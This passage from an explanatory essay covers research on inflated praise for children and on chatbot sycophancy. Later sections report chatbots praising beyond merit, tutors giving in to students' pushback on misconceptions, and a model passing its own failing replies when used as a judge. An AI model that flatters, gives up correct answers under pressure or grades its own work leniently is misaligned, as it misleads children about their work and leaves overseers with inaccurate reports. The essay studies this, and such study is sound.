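The exercise made no reliable difference to pupils with average or high grades, so the three groups had similar feelings overall. It also did not affect grades in the next two terms. This may somewhat reassure parents who worry that acceptance makes children complacent, though such a short exercise was unlikely to change anyone's grades much.

The acceptance came from other young people, so the result does not test Rogers's claim about parents. The pupils also received no new acceptance during the experiment and only recalled what they already had. Still, those with low grades felt better without anyone praising their work or telling them the grade was good. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's record of research it has funded, later experiments have also found ways to give children a sense of unconditional regard and shown that children understand the idea.

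### Who receives the most extravagant praise

Adults tend to overpraise the children they are most worried about. In *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch mothers, to read about six imaginary children and write down what they would say to each. Three children liked themselves and three were often unhappy with themselves. The adults used inflated praise for 33% of the children with low self-esteem and 18% of those with high self-esteem, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

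The researchers found a similar pattern when they filmed 114 parents at home giving their children, aged 7 to 11, twelve arithmetic problems. In about five minutes, the average parent praised the child six times, and a quarter of the praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise (a correlation of −0.23), even when the researchers allowed for how many problems the child got right.

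Brummelman and colleagues identified inflated praise by its wording alone. "Well done!" counted as modest and "Very well done!" as inflated, however well the child had done. This makes inflated praise easy to count, but the studies therefore compare strong wording with mild wording, not undeserved praise with deserved praise. In the arithmetic sessions the average child got eleven of the twelve problems right, so some of the "inflated" praise was probably fair.

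The same habit appears in other forms. In *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2014), 357 parents did a similar writing task and gave person praise to 30% of the children with low self-esteem but 14% of those with high self-esteem. Teachers in *You did incredibly well!* gave more inflated praise to pupils from poorer families than to equally successful pupils from richer ones. They also tended to attribute the poorer pupils' success to effort, which may be why they thought it deserved stronger praise.

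A child may tell a chatbot "my story is rubbish", the kind of remark that led adults to inflate their praise. If the people who rate chatbot replies do the same, training could teach a chatbot to flatter insecure children most, though none of these studies tested this.

### A beautiful drawing and an incredibly beautiful one

Brummelman and colleagues tested the effect of inflated praise on 240 children aged 8 to 12 at NEMO, a science museum in the Netherlands. Each child copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. An experimenter took the drawing away, supposedly to show a professional painter, and returned with a handwritten note from this invented painter. For some children it said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", for others "You made a beautiful drawing!", and for the rest it contained no judgement. The children then chose four more pictures to copy, each time picking either an easy one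 or a difficult one on which they might make many mistakes but would learn a lot.

On average, children chose about two difficult pictures out of four, and the kind of note made no reliable difference. The note's effect depended on the children's self-esteem, which they had rated beforehand on a scale from 0 to 3. For each point lower in self-esteem, children tended to choose 0.65 fewer difficult pictures after the inflated note and 0.72 more after the modest note. Self-esteem made no reliable difference when the painter offered no praise.

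These numbers overstate the effect for most children, since few had self-esteem scores a whole point above or below the average. The interaction between praise and self-esteem accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Compared with modest praise, inflated praise reliably discouraged only children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, which would be about one in ten if the scores followed a bell curve. It encouraged those more than half a standard deviation above average, or about three in ten. Part of the difference could come from modest praise helping insecure children and failing to excite confident ones.

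Brummelman and colleagues think "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that a confident child wants to show she can meet again, while an insecure child fears she can't and picks something easy. They did not measure these fears. But children found all the notes about equally sincere whatever their self-esteem, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that insecure children saw through the compliment.

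Inflated praise also didn't make the children think that the painter had a low opinion of their ability. In *You did incredibly well!*, inflated praise did make a pupil seem less smart, but the children in that experiment read about two pupils who had the same score and received different praise, so they could wonder why one was praised more. The child at the museum saw only her own note. A child alone with a chatbot is in much the same position, at least until she compares replies with a friend.

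### A second experiment with mixed results

For *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) returned to the museum, where 202 children, again aged 8 to 12, played a virtual-reality game. The children copied a straight line in the air 60 times without seeing what they drew. After each attempt, the line turned green for success or red for failure. The computer adjusted the standard to each child's recent attempts, so everyone failed often. Halfway through, a parent spoke to the child through headphones and said "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about how the child had done.

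The researchers measured how much children changed their movements after a failure, because children who cannot see the line need to try different movements to find a better one. Compared with silence, modest praise led children with low self-esteem to vary their movements more and children with high self-esteem to vary them less. Inflated praise had no reliable effect, whatever the child's self-esteem.

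The effects were small, and the researchers had expected only the benefit for less confident children. Together with the drawing experiment, the results support saying "You did well" to an insecure child more strongly than they support the claim that adding "incredibly" does harm. Modest praise also made the most confident children less adventurous in both experiments, which complicates any advice to tone down praise for everybody. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that these children may have wondered why others thought less highly of them than they thought of themselves.

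### Losing after "You're great"

The evidence that person praise harms insecure children is somewhat clearer. In *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise*, 313 Dutch children aged 8 to 13 played a reaction game on a computer, supposedly against a pupil from another school. After a practice round, they saw a message from the game's webmaster and a video of an adult typing it. Some children read "Wow, you're great!", some read "Wow, you did a great job!" and some received no praise. The computer then randomly assigned each child to win or lose.

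Children rated their shame from 0 to 4 before and after the game. Among those who lost, average shame changed as follows.

| Message before losing | Shame before | Shame after |
|---|---|---|
| "Wow, you're great!" | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| "Wow, you did a great job!" | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| No praise | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The person-praise group felt 0.49 standard deviations more shame than the process-praise group, after adjusting for how ashamed the children felt at the start. This is a moderate effect, although the average child still felt little shame. The effect was stronger in children with low self-esteem. Self-esteem made no reliable difference to shame in any other group. Children who won felt less ashamed than before, whatever message they received.

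Brummelman and colleagues propose that "you're great" turns a child's attention to herself, so that when she loses she blames herself rather than how she played. The praise may also suggest that people value her because she does well, which would make it a form of conditional regard. They did not test these explanations against each other, but suggested trying "You're great, no matter what" to see whether the harm disappears.

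The set-up resembles a chatbot more than most praise experiments do, because the children read a short message on a screen from someone they had never met. But they believed a person had watched them play and typed the message, which is an important difference.

### Praise over months and years

Each of these experiments tested one sentence on one occasion. *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), by Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues, followed 120 Dutch parents and children aged 7 to 11 over a longer period. It tested two competing predictions. If inflated praise sets standards that children cannot meet, it should lower their self-esteem. If children believe the praise, they should become narcissistic, meaning that they feel superior to others and entitled to special treatment.

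Both predictions were partly right. Children had lower self-esteem later on if their parents gave them more inflated praise, but the praise was linked with narcissism only in children whose self-esteem was already high. This undermines a suggestion Brummelman and colleagues made after the drawing experiment, that adults might save inflated praise for confident children. Such children may take on harder tasks after hearing it, but they also risk thinking too much of themselves.

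Like the earlier studies of praise at home, this one cannot show that the praise caused either change. The direction of cause and effect is especially doubtful for self-esteem, because adults inflate their praise when a child's self-esteem is low. A parent who notices a child starting to lose confidence may praise her more extravagantly, and her self-esteem may then keep falling for reasons unrelated to praise. Following families over time helps establish which came first, but it cannot rule out a common cause, such as trouble at school.

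Scientific American's *Too Much Praise Promotes Narcissism* describes a larger study from 2015, in which 565 children aged 7 to 11 completed several surveys over 18 months. The researchers distinguished parental warmth from overvaluation, which means seeing one's child as more special and deserving than others. According to Scientific American's *Does Raising Self-Esteem Turn Children into Narcissists?*, overvaluing parents think their child is smarter than she is and lavish praise on her even when she does badly. Warm parents show affection and take an interest in what their child does.

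*The Apple of Daddy's Eye* reviews research in which children whose parents overvalued them became more narcissistic over time but did not gain self-esteem. Parental warmth predicted higher self-esteem instead. Another study found that overvaluing parents were neither warmer nor colder than other parents. These findings are correlational, and parents pass on genes as well as attitudes, which could explain part of the link. Still, the findings fit poorly with the idea that affection spoils children, or that extravagant admiration is just a stronger form of affection.

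Overvaluation may even make affection less secure. *Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self‐esteem in children* describes overvaluing parents as tending to accept their children only while the children meet the parents' high standards. Such parents endorse the statement "I would find it disappointing if my child was just a 'regular' child". A girl with such parents may hear "You're amazing" every day and still have good reason to worry about what will happen if she is ordinary.

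### What a chatbot could do instead

If overpraise and warmth are separate, a chatbot can stop overpraising and still be warm. Suppose the seven-year-old shows it her unfinished dragon story and adds that she is no good at writing. It could reply that it's annoying when a story won't come out right, that wanting cake is a funny reason for a dragon to start trouble, and that readers will want to know who wins the fight. The chatbot would then be kind to her and honest about the story, without trying to cure her doubts by calling her a wonderful writer.

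All of this evidence concerns warmth from people, however, and warmth from a chatbot may mean less to a child. In the report-card experiment, the pupils remembered friends who had stood by them when they could have turned away. A chatbot has no affection to withdraw, so its patience after a mistake may not reassure a child who understands this. A father can truthfully say "I love reading your stories", but the same claim is doubtful from a chatbot. It can still show interest in the stories without claiming to love them, for example by asking about the dragon in one of them.

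A chatbot's friendliness could also seem conditional even if its judgements were fair. If it responded to every correct sum with delight and every wrong one with a flat sentence, a child could reasonably conclude that it was friendly only when she succeeded. If it used the same friendly tone for both, it could tell her that a sum was wrong without making her feel less welcome.

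## What a child can learn from a source that always praises

If the seven-year-old shows someone her drawing of a dragon and they say it is good, she has some evidence that it is. How strong that evidence is depends on what the person says about poor drawings, and she may never have heard them judge one.

### Praise as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount:

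P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) × P(good) / P(praise)

The left side is the probability that the drawing is good, given the praise she heard. Suppose she starts at 0.5, thinking the drawing is as likely to be good as poor. Her teacher is selective, and praises 90% of good drawings and 10% of poor ones. Given 100 drawings of each kind, the teacher would praise 90 good ones and 10 poor ones. Since 90 of those 100 praised drawings are good, the teacher's praise should raise her belief to 0.90.

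Now suppose a chatbot praises 95% of good drawings and 90% of poor ones. It would praise 185 of the same 200 drawings, and 95 of those are good, so its praise should raise her belief that a drawing is good to only about 0.51.

| | Selective teacher | Chatbot that praises almost everything |
|---|---|---|
| Praises good drawings | 90% | 95% |
| Praises poor drawings | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the drawing is good, after praise | 0.90 | 0.51 |
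| Chance that the drawing is good, after no praise | 0.10 | 0.33 |

How much a child can learn from praise depends on how often good work is praised relative to poor work, rather than on the total amount of praise. A grandmother who praises every good drawing and 30% of poor ones is generous, but her praise would still raise the girl's belief that a drawing is good to 0.77. These percentages are only illustrative, though researchers who have measured chatbots' praise find that it barely varies with merit.

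A source that praises almost everything can do two kinds of harm. If the girl knows its habits, she learns nothing from its praise, even when her drawing is excellent. If she mistakes the chatbot for a selective judge, she becomes overconfident. The chatbot praises nine out of ten poor drawings, and each time she puts the probability that the drawing is good at 0.90. After ten poor drawings she would expect about eight to be good, whereas with the selective teacher she would expect about two.

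Some children ignore constant praise while others believe too much of it, and the same child can do each at different ages. A study that measured only children's average confidence could therefore miss much of the harm.

### The teacher who liked every tracing

Before they start school, some children can tell a source that always praises from one that praises selectively. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) tested 40 children aged four and five at a preschool. Each child traced two shapes, trying to stay close to the lines, and an experimenter then hid the tracings in envelopes.

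The child then watched two videos. In each, a teacher looked at six tracings by a boy called Johnny, three plainly good and three plainly bad. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it about the three good ones and "Hm, this one's okay!" about the rest, in an equally positive tone. The experimenter took the child's envelopes out of the room, then came back and said that each teacher had called a different one of her two tracings great. The experimenter asked her which tracing was her best, to show to her own teacher.

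The children chose the envelope with the selective teacher's praise 72.5% of the time. In a similar task, 86 adults did so 87.2% of the time. A child who guessed would have picked that envelope about half the time, so the result could mean that only around 45% of the children noticed the difference and the rest guessed.

Asaba and colleagues also tested whether the children may have valued praise more simply because it came from someone who gave it rarely. With 23 four-year-olds, they replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the three bad tracings, so that both teachers gave equal amounts of praise. Of these children, 73.9% trusted the teacher whose praise matched the work. The group was small, but the result agrees with the first.

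The children did not seem to understand why a teacher might overpraise. When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% of the adults picked the one who praised everything, but only 55% of the children did, which is close to chance. A young child may therefore learn to discount someone's praise without suspecting that person of flattery.

According to Henderlong and Lepper, Jere Brophy argued in 1981 that children under seven take praise literally and rarely consider whether it makes sense, but William Damon argued in 1995 that children can wonder why people need to make things up about them. Brophy could be right that young children miss the motive behind a compliment, even if some notice that a particular person's compliments are unreliable.

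The selective teacher never criticised anything, either. "This one's okay" was enough, because the children could compare it with "that's great".

### Who would notice

The experiment made it easy to notice whether a teacher's verdicts fit the work. The good and bad tracings were clearly different, the two teachers appeared one after the other, and the children, who came from a university preschool, were watching them judge somebody else's work. Asaba and colleagues point out that a child who can't judge a tracing can't tell whether a teacher's verdict fits it. In earlier studies, even school-aged children tended to accept one favourable opinion over several unfavourable ones when they couldn't see the work themselves.

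Suppose the girl thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be selective or to praise almost everything, with the percentages in the table. If it praises a drawing she knows is poor, the odds that it praises almost everything rise from even to nine to one under Bayes' rule. If it praises a drawing she knows is good, the odds hardly change, because both kinds of chatbot usually praise good drawings. She would learn more about the chatbot from its response to one deliberate scribble than from 40 compliments on good drawings.

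A child who can't judge her own drawings can still notice how often she gets praise. If she thinks half of her drawings are poor, five compliments in a row should make her about 96% sure that the chatbot praises almost everything. But a child who thinks 90% of her drawings are good would expect steady praise from a fair judge, so the same five compliments should make her only 67% sure. Children who overrate their work are therefore the slowest to recognize that the chatbot praises almost everything. Young children often do overrate their work, since they tend to predict that they will do better at a task than they can.

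Some Israeli experiments from the 1970s tested how praise becomes less effective, and the results differed by age. In *Effectiveness of social reinforcement as a function of contingent and noncontingent satiation* (Babad and Weisz, 1977), an adult said "yafeh", Hebrew for "good", to five- and seven-year-olds either 2 or 20 times during a ten-minute wait. Only some of the children heard it in response to something they had done. The children then made 75 choices between two options, and the adult said "yafeh" after each right answer.

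Babad and Weisz predicted that hearing the word often would make it a weaker guide to right answers only if children had heard it regardless of what they did. The pattern was clear only among the seven-year-olds. The five-year-olds were influenced more by how often they had heard the word and less by whether they had earned it. This seems somewhat at odds with the four-year-olds who saw through the teacher in the video, but those children had six tracings to check her praise against.

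Two related experiments suggest that when an adult praises children often, they discount that adult rather than the word of praise. In *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* (Babad, 1972), 40 third graders heard "good" from an adult either 2 or 16 times before a similar test. The frequent praise made much less difference if an unfamiliar adult gave the test. In *Effects of social satiation on efficacy of social and nonsocial reinforcers* (Weisz, 1976), a study of 40 second graders, plastic tokens also worked less well as rewards when they came from an adult who had praised the children frequently.

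These experiments did not test machines, but if the same is true of them, a chatbot's empty praise could make its useful feedback less effective. If a chatbot tutor says "great!" whenever a child types anything, its "great!" after a correct sum might no longer help her learn. She might still believe the next chatbot, as the third graders seem to have believed a new adult.

### When praise suggests low ability

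A child who notices that praise is generous may conclude that it is worthless or, worse, that the person giving it thinks little of them. In the 1970s and 1980s, the German psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues showed that people sometimes draw the second conclusion.

Henderlong and Lepper describe one of these experiments, from 1986, in which two adults first took a test so that their "teachers" could estimate their ability. Both then solved a task correctly. The teachers, who were working with the experimenters, praised one of them warmly and told the other only that the answer was right. The adults who were praised tended to conclude that they had done badly on the first test, and felt worse, while the others tended to conclude that they had done well. Both groups probably reasoned that a teacher who thought they were able would take their success for granted.

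Barker and Graham (1987) looked for the same inference in children aged 4 to 12. The children watched videos of two pupils succeeding at an easy task. The teacher told one of them "Good thinking! Way to go!" and said nothing more to the other. Younger children thought the praised pupil was cleverer, and older children thought the other was.

In *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, Kaspar and Stelz (2013) report that a 1990 study found no sign that children under nine infer low ability from praise, and that a 1988 study found this inference becoming steadily more common between 13 and 18. The age at which it appears varies. In a 1979 study by Meyer and colleagues, fifth graders in remedial classes still took praise as a sign of high ability, whereas high school students and adults took it as a sign of low ability.

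Praise can make older children think less of a pupil's ability. The usual explanation is that they take praise as a sign of extra effort, and extra effort as a sign of lower ability. The same trade-off can make effort praise backfire with teenagers. A simpler explanation is that they think the teacher praised the pupil for doing better than expected. In *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards* (Miller and Hom, 1997), 79 pupils in grades four, six and eight compared two children with the same test score. Praise lowered their opinion of a child's ability if they understood the trade-off. Many also explained that the praised child probably did worse most of the time.

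Younger children can also judge ability from a teacher's expectations, if the teacher makes them obvious. Asaba, Gweon and others found in 2020 that by the age of six, children think a pupil is less competent if the pupil's success surprises the teacher. A chatbot that says "Wow, you did it!" after an easy sum could conceivably lead a six-year-old to think, wrongly, that they are less competent.

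Not everyone draws the inference, even among adults. Across earlier studies an average of 64% of participants did. When Kaspar and Stelz tried it with 141 people aged 11 to 96, about 43% thought that the teacher had a lower opinion of the pupil who got the praise, and about 47% thought the opposite. (In their story the teacher also blamed the other pupil for failing a hard test, so the result does not concern praise alone.)

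The inference also requires that the teacher knows how able the pupils are, and that the pupils know the teacher is judging them against each other. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that real classrooms often have two pupils, with nobody else there, who get identical results but different feedback. A child alone with a chatbot is even further from these conditions, since the chatbot has usually not taught her before and she sees only her own praise, like the children who got the painter's note. The effect is more likely with a tutor that keeps a record of her mistakes.

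### A success that nobody can explain

Praise can also leave people with a reputation they are not sure they can keep. Berglas and Jones (1978), in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success*, studied what people do when this happens. Their participants, who were adult college students, went through four steps.

1. Each student worked on a set of problems. Some students had problems they could solve, and others had problems that nobody could solve.
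2. The experimenter told all of them that they had succeeded. Those with the impossible problems had no idea how.
3. Before a second test on similar problems, each student chose between two drugs. One would supposedly improve performance and the other would supposedly impair it.
4. The choice of drug was the result that mattered, because choosing the harmful one would give the student an excuse for doing badly.

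Only the men who were told they had succeeded at impossible problems preferred the drug that would impair them. Women in the same situation did not. A second experiment found the same preference in men, but only when they were told they had succeeded. Berglas and Jones called this behaviour self-handicapping.

Bayes' rule also explains why such an excuse is attractive. In *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg asked 400 adults about an imaginary quiz show. Contestants answered 20 questions and needed eight right answers to pass, but some were handicapped by having only ten of their answers, chosen at random, counted. In the first of two experiments, participants gave contestants who failed a competence rating of 35 out of 100 if ten answers counted and 17 if all 20 did. Failure under a handicap is weaker evidence of low ability, so self-handicapping makes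 failure less informative, much as indiscriminate praise does with success.

Unlike the men given the impossible problems, however, the imaginary quiz show contestants knew how good they were. The quiz show example therefore explains why people want an excuse, but it doesn't show that unearned success makes them want one.

A girl whose chatbot has called every story she writes wonderful might start her entry for the school writing competition at bedtime the night before, which would let her blame tiredness if it goes badly. This is a guess from experiments on adults in which only the men behaved this way. Their false success also came from an official test result, which is harder to dismiss than a compliment from a chatbot.

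### Affection and other evidence

Bayes' rule covers only what a child can learn from praise, and she may want praise for other reasons. In the tracing experiment, the children had a reason to want an honest judgement because they were choosing their best work to show their teacher. A child who shows her grandmother a picture may only want to please her. Asaba and colleagues suggest that younger children may generally look for affirmation more than evaluation, and that children may want more affirmation from parents and more objective judgements from teachers. Nobody knows which a child expects from a chatbot, and it may depend on whether she opened it for homework or for company.

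This objection has some force against the claim that indiscriminate praise is worthless. A compliment can cheer a child up even if she learns nothing from it about her drawing, and Brophy thought that undeserved praise could still encourage children under seven. The objection is weaker against the concern that such praise makes children overconfident. If a girl who wanted affection also takes "This is brilliant" as a judgement, she will still overrate her drawing.

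Children can also judge how good they are from their classmates' drawings, their marks, and their own work. This evidence does correct false praise, but some of it only cancels out the praise instead of teaching them something more. Suppose the girl takes her drawing to the selective teacher, who does not praise it.

- If she has not shown it to anyone else, her belief that it is good falls from 0.5 to 0.10.
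- If she has heard the chatbot's praise and knows that it praises almost everything, she also ends at about 0.10.
- If she has believed the chatbot, she falls from 0.90 to 0.5.

In the last case, the teacher's honest judgement only cancels the chatbot's praise, so the child believes what she did before she heard either. She would need a second honest judgement to learn what the first would have taught her without the chatbot's praise.

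False praise therefore matters more when a child has no other way to learn how good her work is. She can see for herself whether a jigsaw piece fits, and if she gets a sum wrong, she will usually find out at school. But if she shows a story only to a chatbot, she may never get feedback on it from anyone else.

Adults do not always praise as selectively as the teacher in the example. Brophy found that teachers' praise in ordinary classrooms often did not depend on what pupils had done, and that pupils often got it by asking for it. Henderlong and Lepper also cite research on expert tutors in which the least effective ones praised most effusively, although those tutors may have had pupils who needed more cheering up. A child whose parents and teachers praise nearly everything has little to compare a chatbot's praise with, and might reasonably think that people normally talk about drawings this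 way.

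## How much chatbots praise, and what they praise

The percentages in the drawing example were invented, but Vennemeyer and colleagues published measurements of real chatbots in June 2026. They scored how far the praise in a reply exceeded what the user's contribution warranted, given what one would expect of that user.

### Scoring excessive praise

The calculation has four steps.

1. **Observed praise, P.** A language model labels each sentence of the reply as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or none of these, and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. P is the total for each kind.
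2. **Relative performance, V − E.** V is the quality of the contribution and E is the score one would expect from this user, both from 0 to 1. A right answer to a sum has a V of 1 and a wrong answer has a V of 0.
3. **Warranted praise, W.** This is a logistic function of relative performance, W = a / (1 + e^−(b + c(V − E))). It rises as users do better than expected, but levels off at a, so no success can justify unlimited praise.
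4. **Excess praise, X.** This is observed praise minus warranted praise, and never below zero: X = max(0, P − W). A reply that praises too little therefore scores zero. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three kinds of praise.

Two of the researchers read 1,000 chatbot replies and marked whether the praise in each was excessive. They fitted the formula to some of these judgements and kept the rest to test it. The fitted values were about a = 3.22, b = −1.34 and c = 4.23 for all three kinds of praise.

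Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both answer the same sum correctly, and a chatbot tells each of them, "Fantastic answer! That's really impressive work." If these two sentences of outcome praise score 0.6 each, P is 1.2. The reply and its score are made up, but the expected abilities come from the study, in which GPT-5.4 estimated that a five-year-old would solve 5% of such problems and an engineer 97%. The last row shows the same reply if the child's answer is wrong.

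| Illustration | V | E | V − E | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, right answer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.01 | 0 |
| Engineer, right answer | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Five-year-old, wrong answer | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

By the formula, the reply is appropriate for the child who was right and excessive in the other two cases. An engineer might take it as a sign that the chatbot expected very little. The fitted formula depends only on expectations and gives no separate weight to correctness, so the child's wrong answer warrants nearly as much praise as the engineer's right one. A single compliment scoring 0.5 would pass as appropriate after the child's mistake. This is reasonable if the compliment is "You worked through that carefully" and she did, but not if it is "Great answer!" The score measures whether praise is out of proportion,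 so a chatbot could score well and still mislead a child about her sums.

### What four chatbots praised

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested four chatbots on 13,200 items, each pairing an invented user with a message that user might write. The users ranged from a five-year-old to a professor. Some stated who they were, some revealed it over a few turns of conversation, and some had a record of right and wrong answers. Their messages contained answers to problems in mathematics, economics and chemistry, arguments about moral dilemmas, or sentences that sound deep but mean very little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Half of the messages ended with "What do you think?"

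| Chatbot | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, no question asked | Excessive, after "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The first column includes plain remarks such as "That's correct", so its figures are less alarming than they look. The last two figures in the GPT-5.4 row average about 11%, not 15.1%, so one of the three is probably an error. Still, asking for an opinion increased excessive praise in all four chatbots, which is unfortunate for a child who shows a chatbot her story to find out whether it is any good.

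The subject made a much larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but in 41.9% about moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. When the researchers judged replies themselves, they found excessive praise in 2.8% of GPT-5.4's replies to primary-school mathematics problems and 17.0% of Claude's. Overall, they judged praise excessive in 18.6% of Claude's replies and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, but Claude's rate was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's under the formula, so the two are too close to rank.

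Most of the praise was for outcomes, and comparatively little was for the user's traits or effort. This is mildly reassuring for children, since praise for traits has had the worst results in experiments. But the chatbots most often praised results for their insight, in 19.5 to 44.0% of replies depending on the model, and this praise was also the most likely to be excessive. Claude told one user with a shallow argument that most people would not naturally arrive at such an answer. Such praise ranks the user above other people, which Henderlong and Lepper advise against. Praise for completing a task was more often deserved.

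The chatbots praised learning or improvement in at most 2.1% of replies. The test gave them few opportunities to do so, because a chatbot that sees only one answer cannot tell whether it is better than earlier ones. A tutor that keeps a child's earlier work could make that comparison.

The chatbots also didn't adjust their praise much to the user. On problems with right answers, Claude praised about 68% of the time for the least able users and 51% for the most able, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 55 and 60%. On moral questions and deep-sounding sentences, the user's expected ability made almost no difference to how often any of the chatbots gave praise.

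Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted the items into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise across the three kinds together rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The fitted formula puts an engineer who gets an easy sum wrong near the bottom of the range of warranted praise and a five-year-old who gets it right near the top.

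The 200-fold figure overstates how precisely anyone knows how much praise is due. The researchers marked only whether praise was excessive, never how much more a reply could have contained, so their data do little to limit how high the formula sets the top of the range. The results for users who had earned almost no praise are more telling, because DeepSeek's replies to them still averaged 1.29, which is more than one maximum-strength compliment. But observed praise did increase with merit, about fourfold for GPT-5.4. A child who compared many replies could in principle learn something from how strongly a chatbot praised her, even if it nearly always praised her a little.

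### Whether teachers would agree

How much praise is too much is partly a matter of taste, so Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to judge replies given only the definition of praise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers scored 0.581 with each other and an average of 0.454 with the researchers. The two researchers had scored 0.742 with each other. Experienced teachers evidently recognise excessive praise, but they often disagree about which replies contain it.

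The formula still predicted the teachers' judgements fairly well. Given one reply that a teacher found excessive and one that the same teacher did not, it scored the excessive reply higher 84% of the time. The figure was 76% for simply adding up the praise and 70% for asking GPT-5.4 to judge how flattering each reply was. GPT-5.4's lower figure is a reason for developers to be cautious about having one chatbot check another's compliments.

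All the users were invented, and the "five-year-old" presented the same multiple-choice economics questions as the economics professor, in the same words. No item included a child's story or drawing. The conversations were short, and nobody measured how the praise affected anyone, so the study cannot show how much praise would be good for a child.

### A withdrawn update and newer models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Shapira and colleagues describe a similar danger in having people rate replies to their own messages.

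Milder flattery may be harder to notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 adults read chatbots' conversations with other people and rate the chatbots. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to think worse of obsequious chatbots and better of excited ones. A company that relied on complaints might therefore remove the obsequiousness but leave the excitement, which is likely the part a seven-year-old would enjoy most.

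The models in the June test are already dated. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, all released since the June test. One language model played a user who pressed the chatbot for agreement or approval over five messages, and another judged whether the chatbot gave in, praised or blamed beyond the evidence, or otherwise favoured the user unfairly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 now have newer versions.

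Without special instructions, Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26.2% of conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64.4%. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3%. On average, the chatbots broke the rule that praise, criticism and blame should be in proportion in 16% of conversations, so newer models still have this problem. But the tests differ too much to show whether models have improved since June. Pulipaka and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult conversations. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one.

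They found 94% of the failures came after the chatbot's first reply. Short tests like the one by Vennemeyer and colleagues may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot flatters someone who keeps talking to it, as a child may with a chatbot toy.

Developers can change this behaviour considerably through the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its rate of flattery fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of conversations about users' feelings, it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced flattery to 24.9% without making the chatbot colder. This suggests that a chatbot can flatter less without becoming unkind, though the researchers had adjusted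 the prompt to do well on their own test, so it might work less well elsewhere.

### AI tutors and wrong answers

A tutor that accepts a wrong answer as right can do more direct harm than one that overpraises. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research from 2023 in which this mistake was especially harmful because students found it hard to detect. Pupils usually move on after hearing "well done" for a wrong answer, whereas having a right answer marked wrong gives them a reason to check it.

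*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as tutors, would stand by a correction. In each scripted conversation, a student stated a common misconception in mathematics, science, economics or computing, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back. Some students appealed to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), some asked the tutor not to tell them they were wrong, and some used advanced jargon out of place. The tutors accepted or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 conversations.

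The two tutors gave in almost equally often overall, but in different situations. GPT-5.2 gave in to 18.1% of the pleas not to be told and 7.7% of the uses of jargon, while Claude gave in to 8.9% of the pleas and 17.9% of the jargon. The better tutor might therefore depend on whether a child is anxious or tends to show off.

The true rate is probably higher than 14.1%. The same two models also judged the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 had passed all of its own replies that the reviewers marked as failures. The reviewers also checked 98 replies that both models had passed, and marked 10 of them as failures. If those 98 are typical, the tutors gave in about 23% of the time, although the sample is too small to be sure.

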